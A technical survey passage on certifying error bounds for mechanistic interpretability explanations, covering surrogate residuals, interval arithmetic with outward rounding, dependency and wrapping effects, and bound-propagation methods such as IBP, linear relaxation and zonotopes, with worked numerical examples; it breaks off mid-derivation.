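# Rigorous error bounds for interpretability claims: interval arithmetic and certified bound propagation

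## What a proven error bound on an explanation says

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what computation a trained neural network performs by examining its internals. Their explanations describe a simpler procedure that the network, or some part of it, supposedly follows. They usually support an explanation by running the network on a sample of inputs and checking that the simpler procedure gives roughly the same results. To give a rigorous error bound, they must instead prove that, for one particular network, the two results differ by at most a stated amount on every input in a stated set. The tools come from interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers, and from neural network verification, whose most studied problem is proving that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. Most attempts to apply these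 tools to explanations date from 2024 or later.

### Networks, transformers and circuits

A neural network is a function built from layers. In the simplest kind, which *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) takes as its standard case, each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and sets every negative entry of the result to zero. The last operation is called the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max{z, 0}, and each entry that passes through it is a ReLU unit, or neuron. A neuron's value on a given input is its activation. Training sets the weights. The final layer has no ReLU and produces one score, a logit, for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the largest logit.

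Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Each position in the text then has a running vector, which each layer reads and updates by adding its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers pass information. Some layers are small ordinary networks, called MLPs, that work on each position separately. The others consist of attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes non-negative weights that add up to one and set how much it draws from each position available to it. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then mixes information from those positions according to the weights and adds the result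 to the stream. At the end, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.

A mechanistic explanation assigns jobs to such parts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into breaking the network into components, proposing what each component does, and testing the proposals, and they regret how often the field has passed off hypotheses as conclusions. A sentence such as "this head finds the largest number and copies it" is hard to test to any stated precision, because a sentence has no numerical output to compare with the network's. So the first move is to write down a *surrogate*: the simpler computation that the explanation attributes to the network or to one of its parts, as an actual function g. The *residual* is then the difference f(x) − g(x) between the network's output and the surrogate's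 on the same input. (It has nothing to do with the residual stream beyond the name.)

Many surrogates are *circuits*, subsets of the network's components that researchers claim produce a given behaviour. To run a circuit alone, researchers must decide what the remaining components contribute. *Patching* replaces those components' activations with fixed or sampled values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses the notation f_C(x | C̄ = α) for the computation on input x that uses the components in C and holds the rest, C̄, at the values α. The crudest option is to set α to zero. Critics call this arbitrary because such values may never have occurred in training. Other researchers use the average activation over a dataset or activations recorded on other inputs.

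Patching also serves to find circuits in the first place. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, score a component e by running the network on x, overwriting e with the value it takes on an altered input x′, and recording the change in some output measure Y:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x)),

where M_e(x) is the activation of e on x. Averaging S over a dataset and keeping the components with large scores gives a circuit. Nothing in this procedure limits how badly the circuit may do on an input outside the dataset.

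### The statement to prove

Let f be the network, g the surrogate and X the input region, meaning the set of inputs over which the claim is to hold. The target is a number δ together with a proof that

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in X.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a vector. A common choice is the largest absolute value of any entry. Here f can be the whole network or one piece of it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) take f to be a single MLP. They call a trained stand-in δ-equivalent to the original MLP on a set if the two outputs differ by at most δ in every coordinate for every input in the set.

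The true worst case, δ*, is the smallest δ for which the statement holds. It can rarely be computed exactly, so Ladner and Althoff bound it from both sides. A search for bad inputs gives a lower limit, since any input with residual 0.7 shows that δ* is at least 0.7. A verifier gives an upper limit. If the two limits are close, δ* is known almost exactly. If they are far apart, either the search missed a worse input or the proof method is too crude, and we can't tell which from the limits alone.

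A bound on the residual can also prove that the network and the surrogate give the same answer on an input. Suppose f and g output logits, each logit of f is within δ of the corresponding logit of g, and at some x the surrogate's top logit exceeds all the others by more than 2δ. Then the network gives the same answer as the surrogate at x, because the top logit can be at most δ lower in the network and any other can be at most δ higher.

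Several results in this field prove a variant of this statement. Hadad and colleagues prove the closest one, in which the surrogate is a circuit with fixed patched values and X is a union of small balls around chosen inputs. They also prove a patching-robust version, in which the input stays at one of the chosen points while the activations outside the circuit range over everything the network could produce there on inputs from a region. This addresses the objection that a circuit may look sufficient only because of the particular values patched in.

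*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest, so there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. The theorem is that the network is right on at least a fraction b of them. The proof combines a computation C, which takes a network's weights and returns a number, with a general argument that this number is no higher than the true accuracy for any network of this design. Running C on the actual weights gives b. A computed result that, together with a general theorem, proves a property of a particular network is called a *certificate*.

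The accuracy theorem does not mention a surrogate. One can prove it by brute force, running the network on all 16.8 million inputs, without understanding how it works. The explanation shortens the proof by letting the computation rely on the mechanism where the explanation describes it and assume the worst case for everything else. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) generalises this into a test for explanations of any origin. The test turns an explanation into a program that returns a worst-case bound, then measures how close the bound is to the true value and how much computation the program needs.

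Other certificates concern the network's internal behavior. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves for some attention heads that the k tokens with the highest attention weights stay the same for every input in a region. This suits explanations such as "the head attends to the earlier copy of the name". It is a narrower claim than a bounded residual, since a head can keep attending to the same token while the information it passes on changes.

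### Four strengths of evidence

The weakest support for an explanation is a *measurement on samples*. Méloux and colleagues, for instance, compute a circuit's error as the fraction of a dataset on which its answer differs from the network's. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Miller and others in which performance varied so much within a task that a circuit could match the network well on average and poorly on individual inputs. Searching for inputs where the explanation fails is a stricter test than averaging, but finding none proves nothing about untested inputs.

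A *statistical guarantee* adds a confidence level. If the circuit and the network agree on 1,000 inputs drawn independently from some distribution, then with 95% confidence they disagree on less than 0.3% of that distribution. The guarantee does not locate the disagreements or limit their size, and it does not hold for inputs from a different distribution.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reruns a circuit-finding method on many random subsets of its dataset, deleting each example with probability p, and keeps a decision to include or exclude a component only if more than a share τ of the runs agree on it. With confidence 1 − α, those decisions would stay the same under any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. The guarantee covers how stable the choice of circuit is,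 so a circuit could pass and still have a large residual.

A bound *proved over a region* holds at every point in the region, usually an infinite set, with no confidence level attached. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) makes the same distinction between algorithms whose proofs are always valid and "probably sound" algorithms, whose proofs are valid with a chosen probability. Proving a bound usually requires limiting the size of the region. Most regions are small neighbourhoods of selected inputs, and the theorem does not cover the inputs between them.

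A bound proved over all inputs covers everything the network can receive. Gross and colleagues could prove an accuracy theorem of this type partly because their inputs are short and come from a finite list. Such a bound is stronger than one over a region only when both concern the same property. For example, a proved accuracy of 95% over all inputs does not identify which 5% might fail, whereas a residual bound over a small region holds at every point in it.

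A single result can also combine these different strengths of evidence. The certificates of Zhang and colleagues for the first layer of BERT-tiny, a small language model, rest on closed formulas. For deeper layers, their working version estimates one error term from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Even with this margin, a sampled estimate is not a proof, so any conclusion that depends on it is only as strong as the estimate. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe all their certified results as sound, and a search found no counterexample in 450 trials.

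### Sound, complete, tight and vacuous

A network with two ReLU units can illustrate the four terms that describe how well a proof method works. Take f(x) = ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(x − 1), the region X = [0, 2], and the explanation "the network returns its input", so that g(x) = x. The explanation is exact up to x = 1. Beyond that, the second unit switches on and the residual reaches −0.5 at x = 2, so δ* = 0.5. Testing only the points 0, 0.5 and 1 would show no error.

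We can bound the residual crudely by letting each term vary over its full range independently of the others. The first unit lies in [0, 2], half the second in [0, 0.5], and g in [0, 2]. The residual therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 − 2 = −2.5 and 2 − 0 − 0 = 2, which proves δ = 2.5.

The method is *sound*, meaning that it never certifies a false statement, and the residual never exceeds 2.5. Reporting the largest residual among the three test points as a bound would be unsound, because it would falsely certify δ = 0. The crude bound is not *tight*, meaning close to the true value, because it is five times too large. It is also *vacuous*, meaning true but too loose to exclude anything of interest. The outputs of f lie in [0, 1.5] and those of g in [0, 2], so f and g could differ by at most 2 whatever they compute. A proved minimum accuracy is vacuous when it is at or near 0%. Gross and colleagues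 measure the tightness of a proved minimum as b divided by the true accuracy.

The crude method can't determine whether the residual stays within 1. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a verifier as returning "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A *complete* method never returns "unknown", and when it returns "violated" the property is false. The crude method is incomplete, but applying it to pieces of X of width w gives a bound of 0.5 + w, so four pieces of width 0.5 are enough to prove that the residual stays within 1. Finer pieces can prove any limit above 0.5, and the point x = 2 is a counterexample to any limit below 0.5.

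Checking every case takes very little computation when there is one input, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of inputs and neurons. Li and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows a generally fast method. They see a trade-off between tightness and scale as the main obstacle in verification. Because of this trade-off, a failure to certify an explanation may mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the method is too loose to show that it is right.

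### What a bound leaves open

A person chooses the function g to represent an explanation given in words, and no theorem about f and g shows that g captures the explanation's meaning. A generous choice can make the bound easy to prove. In the extreme case, g = f gives δ = 0 and explains nothing. A bound is therefore informative only if there is a separate reason to think that g is simpler than the network. Ladner and Althoff give an example for internal quantities: a surrogate whose features are the same for every input would get a perfect stability score while bearing no relation to the model. For circuits, g also includes the patched values α, so a circuit certified with zeros outside it is a different surrogate from the same circuit with averages outside it.

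A small δ also does not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues stress that incompatible circuits can satisfy the usual criteria equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and found apparently valid but mutually inconsistent mechanisms for the same model. If two surrogates are each within δ of the network on X, they are within 2δ of each other there, but they may compute those outputs in quite different ways.

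The proof does not cover the choice of X either. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that simplified versions of models matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on tests of systematic generalisation, so a region drawn around familiar data can miss the inputs that matter. A region can also be too small to contain anything else a user would type. Zhang and colleagues perturb the vectors that stand for tokens, and by their calibration a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another, so a ball of that size contains only the original sentence.

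Ladner and Althoff use an input region closer to language. For each word, they collect synonyms and take the smallest convex set containing their vectors, so that every combination of synonyms falls inside. Verifiers cannot yet propagate that set through a full language model, so at each deeper layer Ladner and Althoff build a new region around activations from sampled inputs. The bound on each such region is proved, but there is no proof that an untested combination of synonyms falls inside the region.

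## Interval arithmetic and outward rounding

The crude bound on the two-neuron network came from interval arithmetic, which gave each term a range and then combined the ranges. An interval [a, b] represents a number between a and b. Interval arithmetic replaces each operation on numbers with an operation on intervals, and the resulting interval contains every value the original operation could produce. Rump (2010), in a survey of the field, credits much of the theory to a handwritten master's thesis that Sunaga finished in Tokyo in 1956. The thesis received little attention, and the method became popular only through Moore's 1962 doctoral thesis.

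### The rules and the theorem behind them

To add two intervals, add the lower ends and add the upper ends. To subtract, pair the smallest first number with the largest second number, and the other way round:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

A product takes its extreme values at the endpoints, but the signs determine which ones, so the rule tries all four:

[a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

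For example, [−1, 2] × [3, 4] = [−4, 8]. Division works the same way as long as the divisor does not contain zero.

For an increasing function, the values at the endpoints of the input interval are the endpoints of the output interval. The exponential maps [a, b] to [eᵃ, eᵇ], and ReLU maps [−1, 2] to [0, 2]. For a decreasing function, the two ends swap. Some functions in neural networks decrease and then increase, such as SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which has its minimum near x = −1.28. If the input interval contains that point, the function's value there is the lower end of the output interval.

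If a formula f is built from such operations, replacing each one with its interval version gives the *natural interval extension* of f, written F. Tucker (2005), in *Validated Numerics for Pedestrians*, states what he calls the fundamental theorem of interval analysis: F([a, b]) contains f(x) for every x in [a, b], and shrinking the input interval never produces values outside the earlier result. The proof goes through the formula one operation at a time, showing that if an operation's input intervals contain the true values, its output interval does too. A neural network is a long formula of this kind, so the theorem holds for it whatever it has learned. Since soundness follows almost automatically, the difficulty is in making the bounds tight.

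A second theorem in Tucker's paper covers cutting the input interval into pieces and taking the union of the results. If every intermediate quantity changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in x, the overestimate shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the pieces. This is why pieces of width w gave a bound of 0.5 + w in the two-neuron example. But halving every side of a box in n dimensions produces 2ⁿ boxes, which is too many when a single token's vector in even a small language model has dozens of entries.

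### Floating-point numbers and outward rounding

The rules above assume exact real numbers. Computers most often approximate these with floating-point numbers (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023, *Floating-point arithmetic*). A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits, 24 in single precision and 53 in double precision, multiplied by a power of two. The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers therefore grow with their magnitude.

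Since 1985, the IEEE 754 standard has defined the result of each basic operation as the exact answer rounded to a representable number. The usual mode rounds to the nearest one and breaks ties by picking the one whose last binary digit is zero. In double precision, the relative error of a single operation is then at most 2⁻⁵³, unless the result is extremely large or small.

Errors this small can still ruin an answer. Consider 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision. The number 2²⁴ is 16,777,216, and the next representable number is 2²⁴ + 2. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 falls exactly halfway between them, the tie goes to 2²⁴, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. The true answer is 1. (Computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 would have given 1, so the order of operations matters.)

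IEEE 754 also has a mode that rounds down and a mode that rounds up. *Outward rounding* rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 then becomes [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2], and subtracting 2²⁴ gives [0, 2]. This interval is a poor estimate of 1, but it does contain 1, and its width shows that precision was lost.

Repeating a calculation in higher precision is no substitute. Rump gives the expression

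21b² − 2a² + 55b⁴ − 10a²b² + a/(2b), with a = 77617 and b = 33096.

Single, double and extended precision all return about 1.1726, but the true value is about −0.8274, so all three get even the sign wrong. The terms before the fraction add up to exactly −2. But 55b⁴ is about 6.6 × 10¹⁹, and neighbouring double-precision numbers near that size are 8,192 apart, so the −2 is lost to rounding. With outward rounding in double precision, the result would be an interval at least 8,192 wide, which would make the loss of accuracy obvious.

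Applied literally, the endpoint rules are slow on matrices because each multiplication needs case distinctions and changes of rounding mode. Describing a box by its centre c and radius r, both vectors, is faster. A matrix W sends this box into the box with centre Wc and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. When Rump multiplied two 2,000 × 2,000 interval matrices, the endpoint rules took 145 times as long as an ordinary matrix product, and the centre-and-radius form took 4.25 times as long. The faster form can give somewhat wider results when both factors are intervals. For example, it encloses [1, 3] × [5, 9] in [1, 27] instead of [5, 27].

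A program can also keep the usual rounding mode and add a proven allowance at the end. For a sum of n products xᵢyᵢ, the total rounding error is at most

γₙ · Σ|xᵢyᵢ|, where γₙ = nu/(1 − nu),

in whatever order the computer adds them, provided that no product is too small to represent. Here u is the largest relative error of one operation. With n = 4,096, γₙ is about 5 × 10⁻¹³ in double precision (u = 2⁻⁵³) and about 0.00024 in single precision (u = 2⁻²⁴).

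Neural networks also use the exponential and the hyperbolic tangent, which the guarantee does not cover. Rump believes that today's libraries compute such functions correctly to the second-to-last binary digit, but he rules out using them as they are because nobody has proved it. Rigorous work needs either a library with proven error bounds or an explicit assumption about the accuracy of an ordinary one.

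### Checking an answer after computing it

Replacing every number in an existing algorithm with an interval usually fails when the algorithm is long. Rump tried this with Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving n linear equations in n unknowns. On random matrices, the interval version broke down in 96% of cases at n = 60 and in every case at n = 70, although ordinary floating-point arithmetic handles such matrices well.

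*A posteriori verification* avoids the long chain of interval operations. First, compute an approximate answer by any means. Then use a theorem to bound its error, and use interval arithmetic only to check the theorem's conditions. Suppose we want the x that satisfies Ax = b. Ordinary software returns an approximate solution x̃ and an approximate inverse R of the matrix A, with no guarantee for either. The *defect* b − Ax̃ measures how badly x̃ fails the equation. (Numerical analysts usually call this the residual, but it has nothing to do with the difference between a network and a surrogate.) Let e be the unknown error, the true solution minus x̃. Then Ae = b − Ax̃, and therefore

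e = R(b − Ax̃) + (I − RA)e,

where I is the identity matrix. Taking norms and moving the terms with e to one side gives

‖e‖ ≤ ‖R(b − Ax̃)‖ / (1 − ‖I − RA‖), provided that ‖I − RA‖ < 1.

A program can evaluate the right-hand side with outward rounding. The condition ‖I − RA‖ < 1 also proves that A is invertible, so we don't need to assume that a solution exists. R can come from any method, because a bad R makes the test fail and never yields a wrong bound.

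For example, take 3x = 1 with x̃ = 0.333 and R = 0.33. The defect is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, and R times the defect is 0.00033. Since 1 − 0.33 × 3 = 0.01, the bound is 0.00033/(1 − 0.01) = 0.000333…, which here equals the true error.

The defect alone does not bound the error. For the equation 0.000001·x = 0.000001, the guess x̃ = 0 has a defect of only 0.000001, yet its error is 1. R accounts for how strongly the equation magnifies a defect into an error. Rump describes a more troubling case, a differential equation for a heated metal band. He proved that the discretised version, which replaces the continuous band with a grid of points, has a lopsided solution, but the only known nonzero solution of the original equation is symmetric. The proof about the simplified problem was therefore no guide to the original. Similarly, a bound on a surrogate's behaviour means little for the network without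 a bound on the distance between them.

A refined version of the test took 7.7 times as long as ordinary Gaussian elimination to solve 2,000 equations. The same separation of search and proof suits explanations of networks. Researchers can find a surrogate by training, intuition or inspecting a few examples, because only the final inequality needs a proof.

The field, known as validated numerics, has settled several questions in pure mathematics. In 2002 Tucker solved the fourteenth problem on Stephen Smale's list for the new century by proving that the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, have the chaotic attractor that computer simulations had shown for decades. In 1995 Hass, Hutchings and Schlafly used interval methods to settle the double-bubble conjecture for equal volumes, which describes the smallest surface that encloses two such volumes.

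Two papers from September 2026 show current practice. *Convex counterexamples to the Schiffer and Pompeiu conjectures* (2026) refutes two conjectures that would have singled out the ball among all shapes. Its programs accept an inequality between two enclosures only if it holds for every pair of points in them, and they reject any infinite or undefined result. *Nondegeneracy of the Sadovskii vortex* (2026), on a pair of touching vortices that travel together, applies similar rules. Its code reads each input decimal as an exact fraction and encloses it before calculating, because a number such as 0.1 has no exact binary floating-point form.

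### The dependency problem

The fundamental theorem does not limit how much wider than necessary an interval can be. One cause of excess width is the *dependency problem*, which can occur when a variable appears more than once in an expression. For example, x − x is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The rule treats the two occurrences of x as independent, so it allows one to be 0 while the other is 1.

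The width of the result depends on how the formula is written. On [1, 4], the expression x² − 4x gives [1, 16] − [4, 16] = [−15, 12]. The equivalent expression (x − 2)² − 4 gives [−4, 0], which is the exact range. Rump states that, in general, the interval result is exact, apart from rounding, if each variable appears only once. Most formulas can't be rewritten this way, and there is no general method for finding the best form.

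Reformulating a calculation can make its interval bounds much tighter, as Newton's method for √2 shows. The method repeatedly replaces an estimate x with x − (x² − 2)/(2x). Rump ran this with an interval in place of x, starting from [1.4, 1.5]. The formula contains x three times, and after five rounds the interval had grown to about [−12.2, 8.5]. He then used the full interval only in the slope 2x and evaluated x² − 2 at the interval's midpoint. Starting from the much wider [1, 2], this version produced an interval about 10⁻¹⁴ wide containing √2 after four rounds.

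The residual of an explanation has the same form as x − x, because f(x) and g(x) depend on the same input. Subtracting an enclosure of one from an enclosure of the other treats them as if their inputs could differ. If the surrogate is perfect, so that f = g, and the output ranges over [0, 10], the subtraction gives [−10, 10], although the residual is zero everywhere. With separate enclosures, the proven δ cannot be smaller than the average of the widths of the two output ranges over the input region, however good the explanation is. A useful bound needs either a very small region or a method that keeps track of what f and g have in common.

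Dependencies also arise inside a single network. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. If every entry grows by 1%, the size also grows by 1% and the output barely changes. Interval arithmetic treats the entries and the size as if they varied independently. Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculate in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* that the resulting bound on the output's relative change can be nearly twice the input's relative change, even when the output's true change is close to zero.

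### The wrapping effect

Intervals also widen when a calculation rotates them, which is called the *wrapping effect*. A list of intervals, one for each coordinate, describes a box with sides parallel to the axes. If a calculation rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around the result is √2 times as wide as the original square. The next step of the calculation starts from that box, including the corners that no true value can reach.

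Xie and Alanwar adapt an example from Moore in which the enlargement outruns everything else. A pair of numbers h starts at (0, 0) and changes at each step by

hₜ = U·hₜ₋₁ + (½, ½)·xₜ, with U = 0.6 × (1 1; −1 1).

The semicolon separates the rows of the matrix, and each input xₜ lies between −ε and ε. The matrix U rotates h by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.6√2, or about 0.85. The effect of old inputs therefore fades, and the length of h never exceeds about 4.7ε.

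Now follow the boxes. The centre stays at zero, and the radius changes according to |U|. Each row of |U| adds up to 1.2, so a radius of r becomes 1.2r + ε/2 at the next step. Starting from zero, this gives

rₜ = 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1).

At step 50 the radius is about 22,750ε, around 5,000 times the true limit, and it goes on growing without end.

The overestimate comes from forming a new box after each step. Applying U twice is the same as multiplying by U² = 0.36 × (0 2; −2 0), and the absolute values in each row of U² add up to 0.72. Multiplying the matrices first and then forming a box would therefore shrink the old radius to 72%, while forming a box after each step multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. A deep network has nonlinear operations between its matrices, so one can't multiply them all beforehand. Another remedy is to use a disk instead of a box. Rotating a disk leaves it unchanged, and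 in this example a disk stays within the true limit of about 4.7ε.

### Boxes over long texts

Xie and Alanwar then measured how boxes behave in trained state-space models that apply a similar update thousands of times. State-space models, such as Mamba, are an alternative to transformers. They process text one token at a time and store information about it in a state of fixed size. Each number in the state follows hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where aₜ is a decay factor and uₜ is the new input. The study used small, two-layer models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The certificates cover those classifications, not explanations of the models. But a bound on an explanation would have to pass through the same updates, so the growth of the boxes would affect it too.

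In Mamba, minGRU, and S4D with real decay factors, aₜ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a single number, so the state is never rotated. Xie and Alanwar prove that boxes are *exact in time* for these layers, meaning that, given the intervals for aₜ and uₜ at each step, the final interval is the smallest one that contains every reachable state, however long the text. All the looseness comes from computing the intervals for aₜ and uₜ.

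Xie and Alanwar measured that looseness by slightly perturbing every token's vector and looking at the margin, the lead of the predicted class over the other. They divided the loss of margin in the interval bound by the largest loss predicted from the network's gradients. The ratio was large, ranging from about 500 to 178,000 over ten models with ordinary training. It hardly depended on the text's length. Extending the text before the review from 256 to 4,096 tokens multiplied the median ratio by between 0.69 and 1.06.

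S4D behaves very differently with complex decay factors, because multiplying by a complex number rotates a box as well as scaling it, and a larger box is then needed to enclose the rotated one (the wrapping effect). In the two models of this type, the ratio was about 10⁶⁵ with no text before the review. With 1,024 or more tokens before it, the bounds were too large for double precision on almost every review. Xie and Alanwar then ran the same weights and reviews with disks instead of boxes, and the ratio stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length, so the huge bounds came from the boxes rather than the networks.

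LSTM and GRU, two older recurrent designs, compute their decay factors from the previous state, so each step mixes all the numbers in the state. Xie and Alanwar perturbed one token in these networks and looked for the largest perturbation under which they could still prove the classification. By the time the token was 16 positions from the end of the text, that perturbation had shrunk to about 0.01% of its starting value or less. From 128 positions on, interval bounds proved nothing. In the typical review, disturbances died out in the real network, but the interval calculation magnified them by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per token. Zonotopes, which track how values vary together, could prove the classification for tokens further from the end.

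Even where boxes were exact in time, they could certify only tiny perturbations. Xie and Alanwar could certify nothing for normally trained models when they let each word change to a synonym. Training a network to keep its boxes small helped a great deal. One minGRU-type model trained this way reached 83.7% accuracy, and 72.2% of reviews had certificates that held however many times a fixed preceding text was repeated. Such training is of limited use for explaining a network that already exists.

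Xie and Alanwar first computed all these bounds in double precision with ordinary rounding, so the bounds were not yet strictly proofs. They then recomputed most of the certificates with outward rounding. No certificate was lost in any of the 363 combinations of trained model and setting that had one, and one review gained a certificate through a second method of checking. A later run covered 309 further combinations with 208,020 certificates, and no certificate changed. In the first recomputation, the proven margins moved by less than one part in a million, which is negligible next to a looseness of 500 or more.

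These results rest on the assumption that the library's exponential, square root and similar functions err by at most two units in the last binary place. Xie and Alanwar measured errors of at most one unit over ten million random inputs per function, but did not prove the two-unit limit. In the first run, one of their validity checks failed on a single review that had no certificate. The check passed only after they amended it, a change their advance plan did not provide for.

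The recomputation left out the zonotopes, the disks and several smaller experiments. It also left out the boxes for LSTM and GRU because, according to Xie and Alanwar, outward rounding would destroy every one of those certificates. The interval versions of these networks magnify rounding errors just as they magnify perturbations, and about 1,460 unperturbed tokens surround the perturbed one.

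## Carrying bounds through a network, and through the difference of two networks

In bound propagation, a verifier bounds a network's output by computing ranges for the first layer, using them to compute ranges for the second, and so on to the last layer. The main methods differ in how much information they keep about how neurons depend on the input and on one another. A very small network is enough to show these differences.

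Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let the network have three neurons:

p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(−x), s = ReLU(x − 0.5).

It returns f(x) = p + q + 0.05s. Since p + q is |x|, someone might explain the network as returning the size of its input. The surrogate is then g(x) = p + q, which leaves out s. The residual is 0.05s, which is zero up to x = 0.5 and rises to 0.025 at x = 1. Its true range is therefore [0, 0.025], and we can judge each method by how close its bounds are to this range.

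### One interval for each neuron

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives each neuron one interval and applies the rules of the previous section layer by layer. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Durand (2025) notes in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* that IBP extends easily to other architectures.

In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so IBP puts p and q in [0, 1]. The input of s lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so s lies in [0, 0.5]. Combining these ranges puts f in [0, 2.025] and g in [0, 2]. But g is |x|, which never exceeds 1. IBP gives 2 because of the dependency problem, since it ignores that p and q can't both be 1 for the same x. Subtracting g's range from f's gives [−2, 2.025] for the residual, which is about 80 times too large.

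### Linear relaxation

A tighter approach bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input instead of by constants. A weighted sum of linear functions is still linear, so only ReLU causes difficulty, and not always. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0 the output is z, and if u ≤ 0 the output is 0. Such a unit is *stable*. If l < 0 < u, the unit is *unstable*: its graph bends at zero, and no single line describes it. The smallest convex region containing that graph (convex means without dents or holes) is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its upper edge gives

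ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

From below, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays under the graph.

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are the best-known methods that use such lines. IBP runs from inputs to outputs, while these methods carry two linear functions from the outputs back to the inputs, as *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes. This is called *backward substitution*. To find an upper bound, the methods write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. They then replace each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a linear function of the previous layer, and they repeat the process until only the inputs remain.

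The last step turns the linear function into a number. If every coordinate of x is within ε of the corresponding coordinate of x₀, then Ax + c is at most

Ax₀ + c + ε·Σ|Aᵢ|.

(The formula in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) also covers other ways of measuring distance.)

In the example, the upper lines are p ≤ (x + 1)/2 and q ≤ (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when these are added, so g ≤ 1, whereas IBP gave only g ≤ 2. The lower lines are p ≥ αx and q ≥ −βx, so g ≥ (α − β)x. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives only g ≥ −1, while setting α = β gives g ≥ 0, the best possible lower bound.

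Slopes matter this much in large networks too. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search for good slopes doesn't have to be proved correct. The same was true of the search for the approximate inverse R in the previous section.

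For the third neuron, s ≤ 0.25(x + 1), so f ≤ 1 + 0.0125(x + 1) ≤ 1.025. Linear relaxation therefore puts f in [0, 1.025] and g in [0, 1]. Subtracting these ranges gives [−1, 1.025] for f − g. Because both ranges are already exact, bounding f or g separately by another method cannot narrow this result.

In deeper networks the ranges stop being exact. Each unstable unit leaves a gap between its upper and lower lines, and later layers multiply the gaps. The method also needs l and u for every unit before it can draw the lines, so it runs a backward pass for each layer, not only for the output. Durand finds such approximations especially imprecise for networks not trained to be robust, which are the ones interpretability researchers usually study.

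### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* describes every neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms e₁, e₂, …, each of which lies between −1 and 1. A neuron with centre c and coefficients gᵢ lies within Σ|gᵢ| of c. Weighted sums are exact, since the program only has to add up coefficients. An unstable ReLU needs an approximation. With λ = u/(u − l) and h = −λl/2, the usual rule is

ReLU(z) = λz + h + h·e,

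where e is a new error term. This places the output in a band with parallel sides, between λz and λz + 2h, and e records where in the band it is.

With x = e₁, the example gives

p = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂ and q = −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₃.

The sum is 0.5 + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, so g lies in [0, 1] again. The range for f is [−0.01875, 1.025]. Its lower end is slightly looser than before because the band around s includes negative values, which s cannot take.

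Unlike a pair of lines, a zonotope tracks each approximation error as a separate term, so if the same error reaches the output by two routes with opposite signs, it cancels. But each unstable neuron adds another term to carry. CORA and PyRAT, two tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe, work mainly with zonotopes.

### Joining the two networks

An obvious way to restore the shared input is to combine f and g into a single network that takes x and returns f(x) − g(x), then run an ordinary verifier on it. In the example, this network has five neurons: p, q and s from f, and the copies p′ and q′ from g. Its output is p + q + 0.05s − p′ − q′.

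This barely helps. IBP still gives [−2, 2.025]. In linear relaxation, p has a positive sign and p′ a negative one, so the upper bound uses the upper line for p and the lower line for p′. The same function of the same input gets two different descriptions, which don't cancel. What remains is

1 + 0.0125(x + 1) − (α − β)x.

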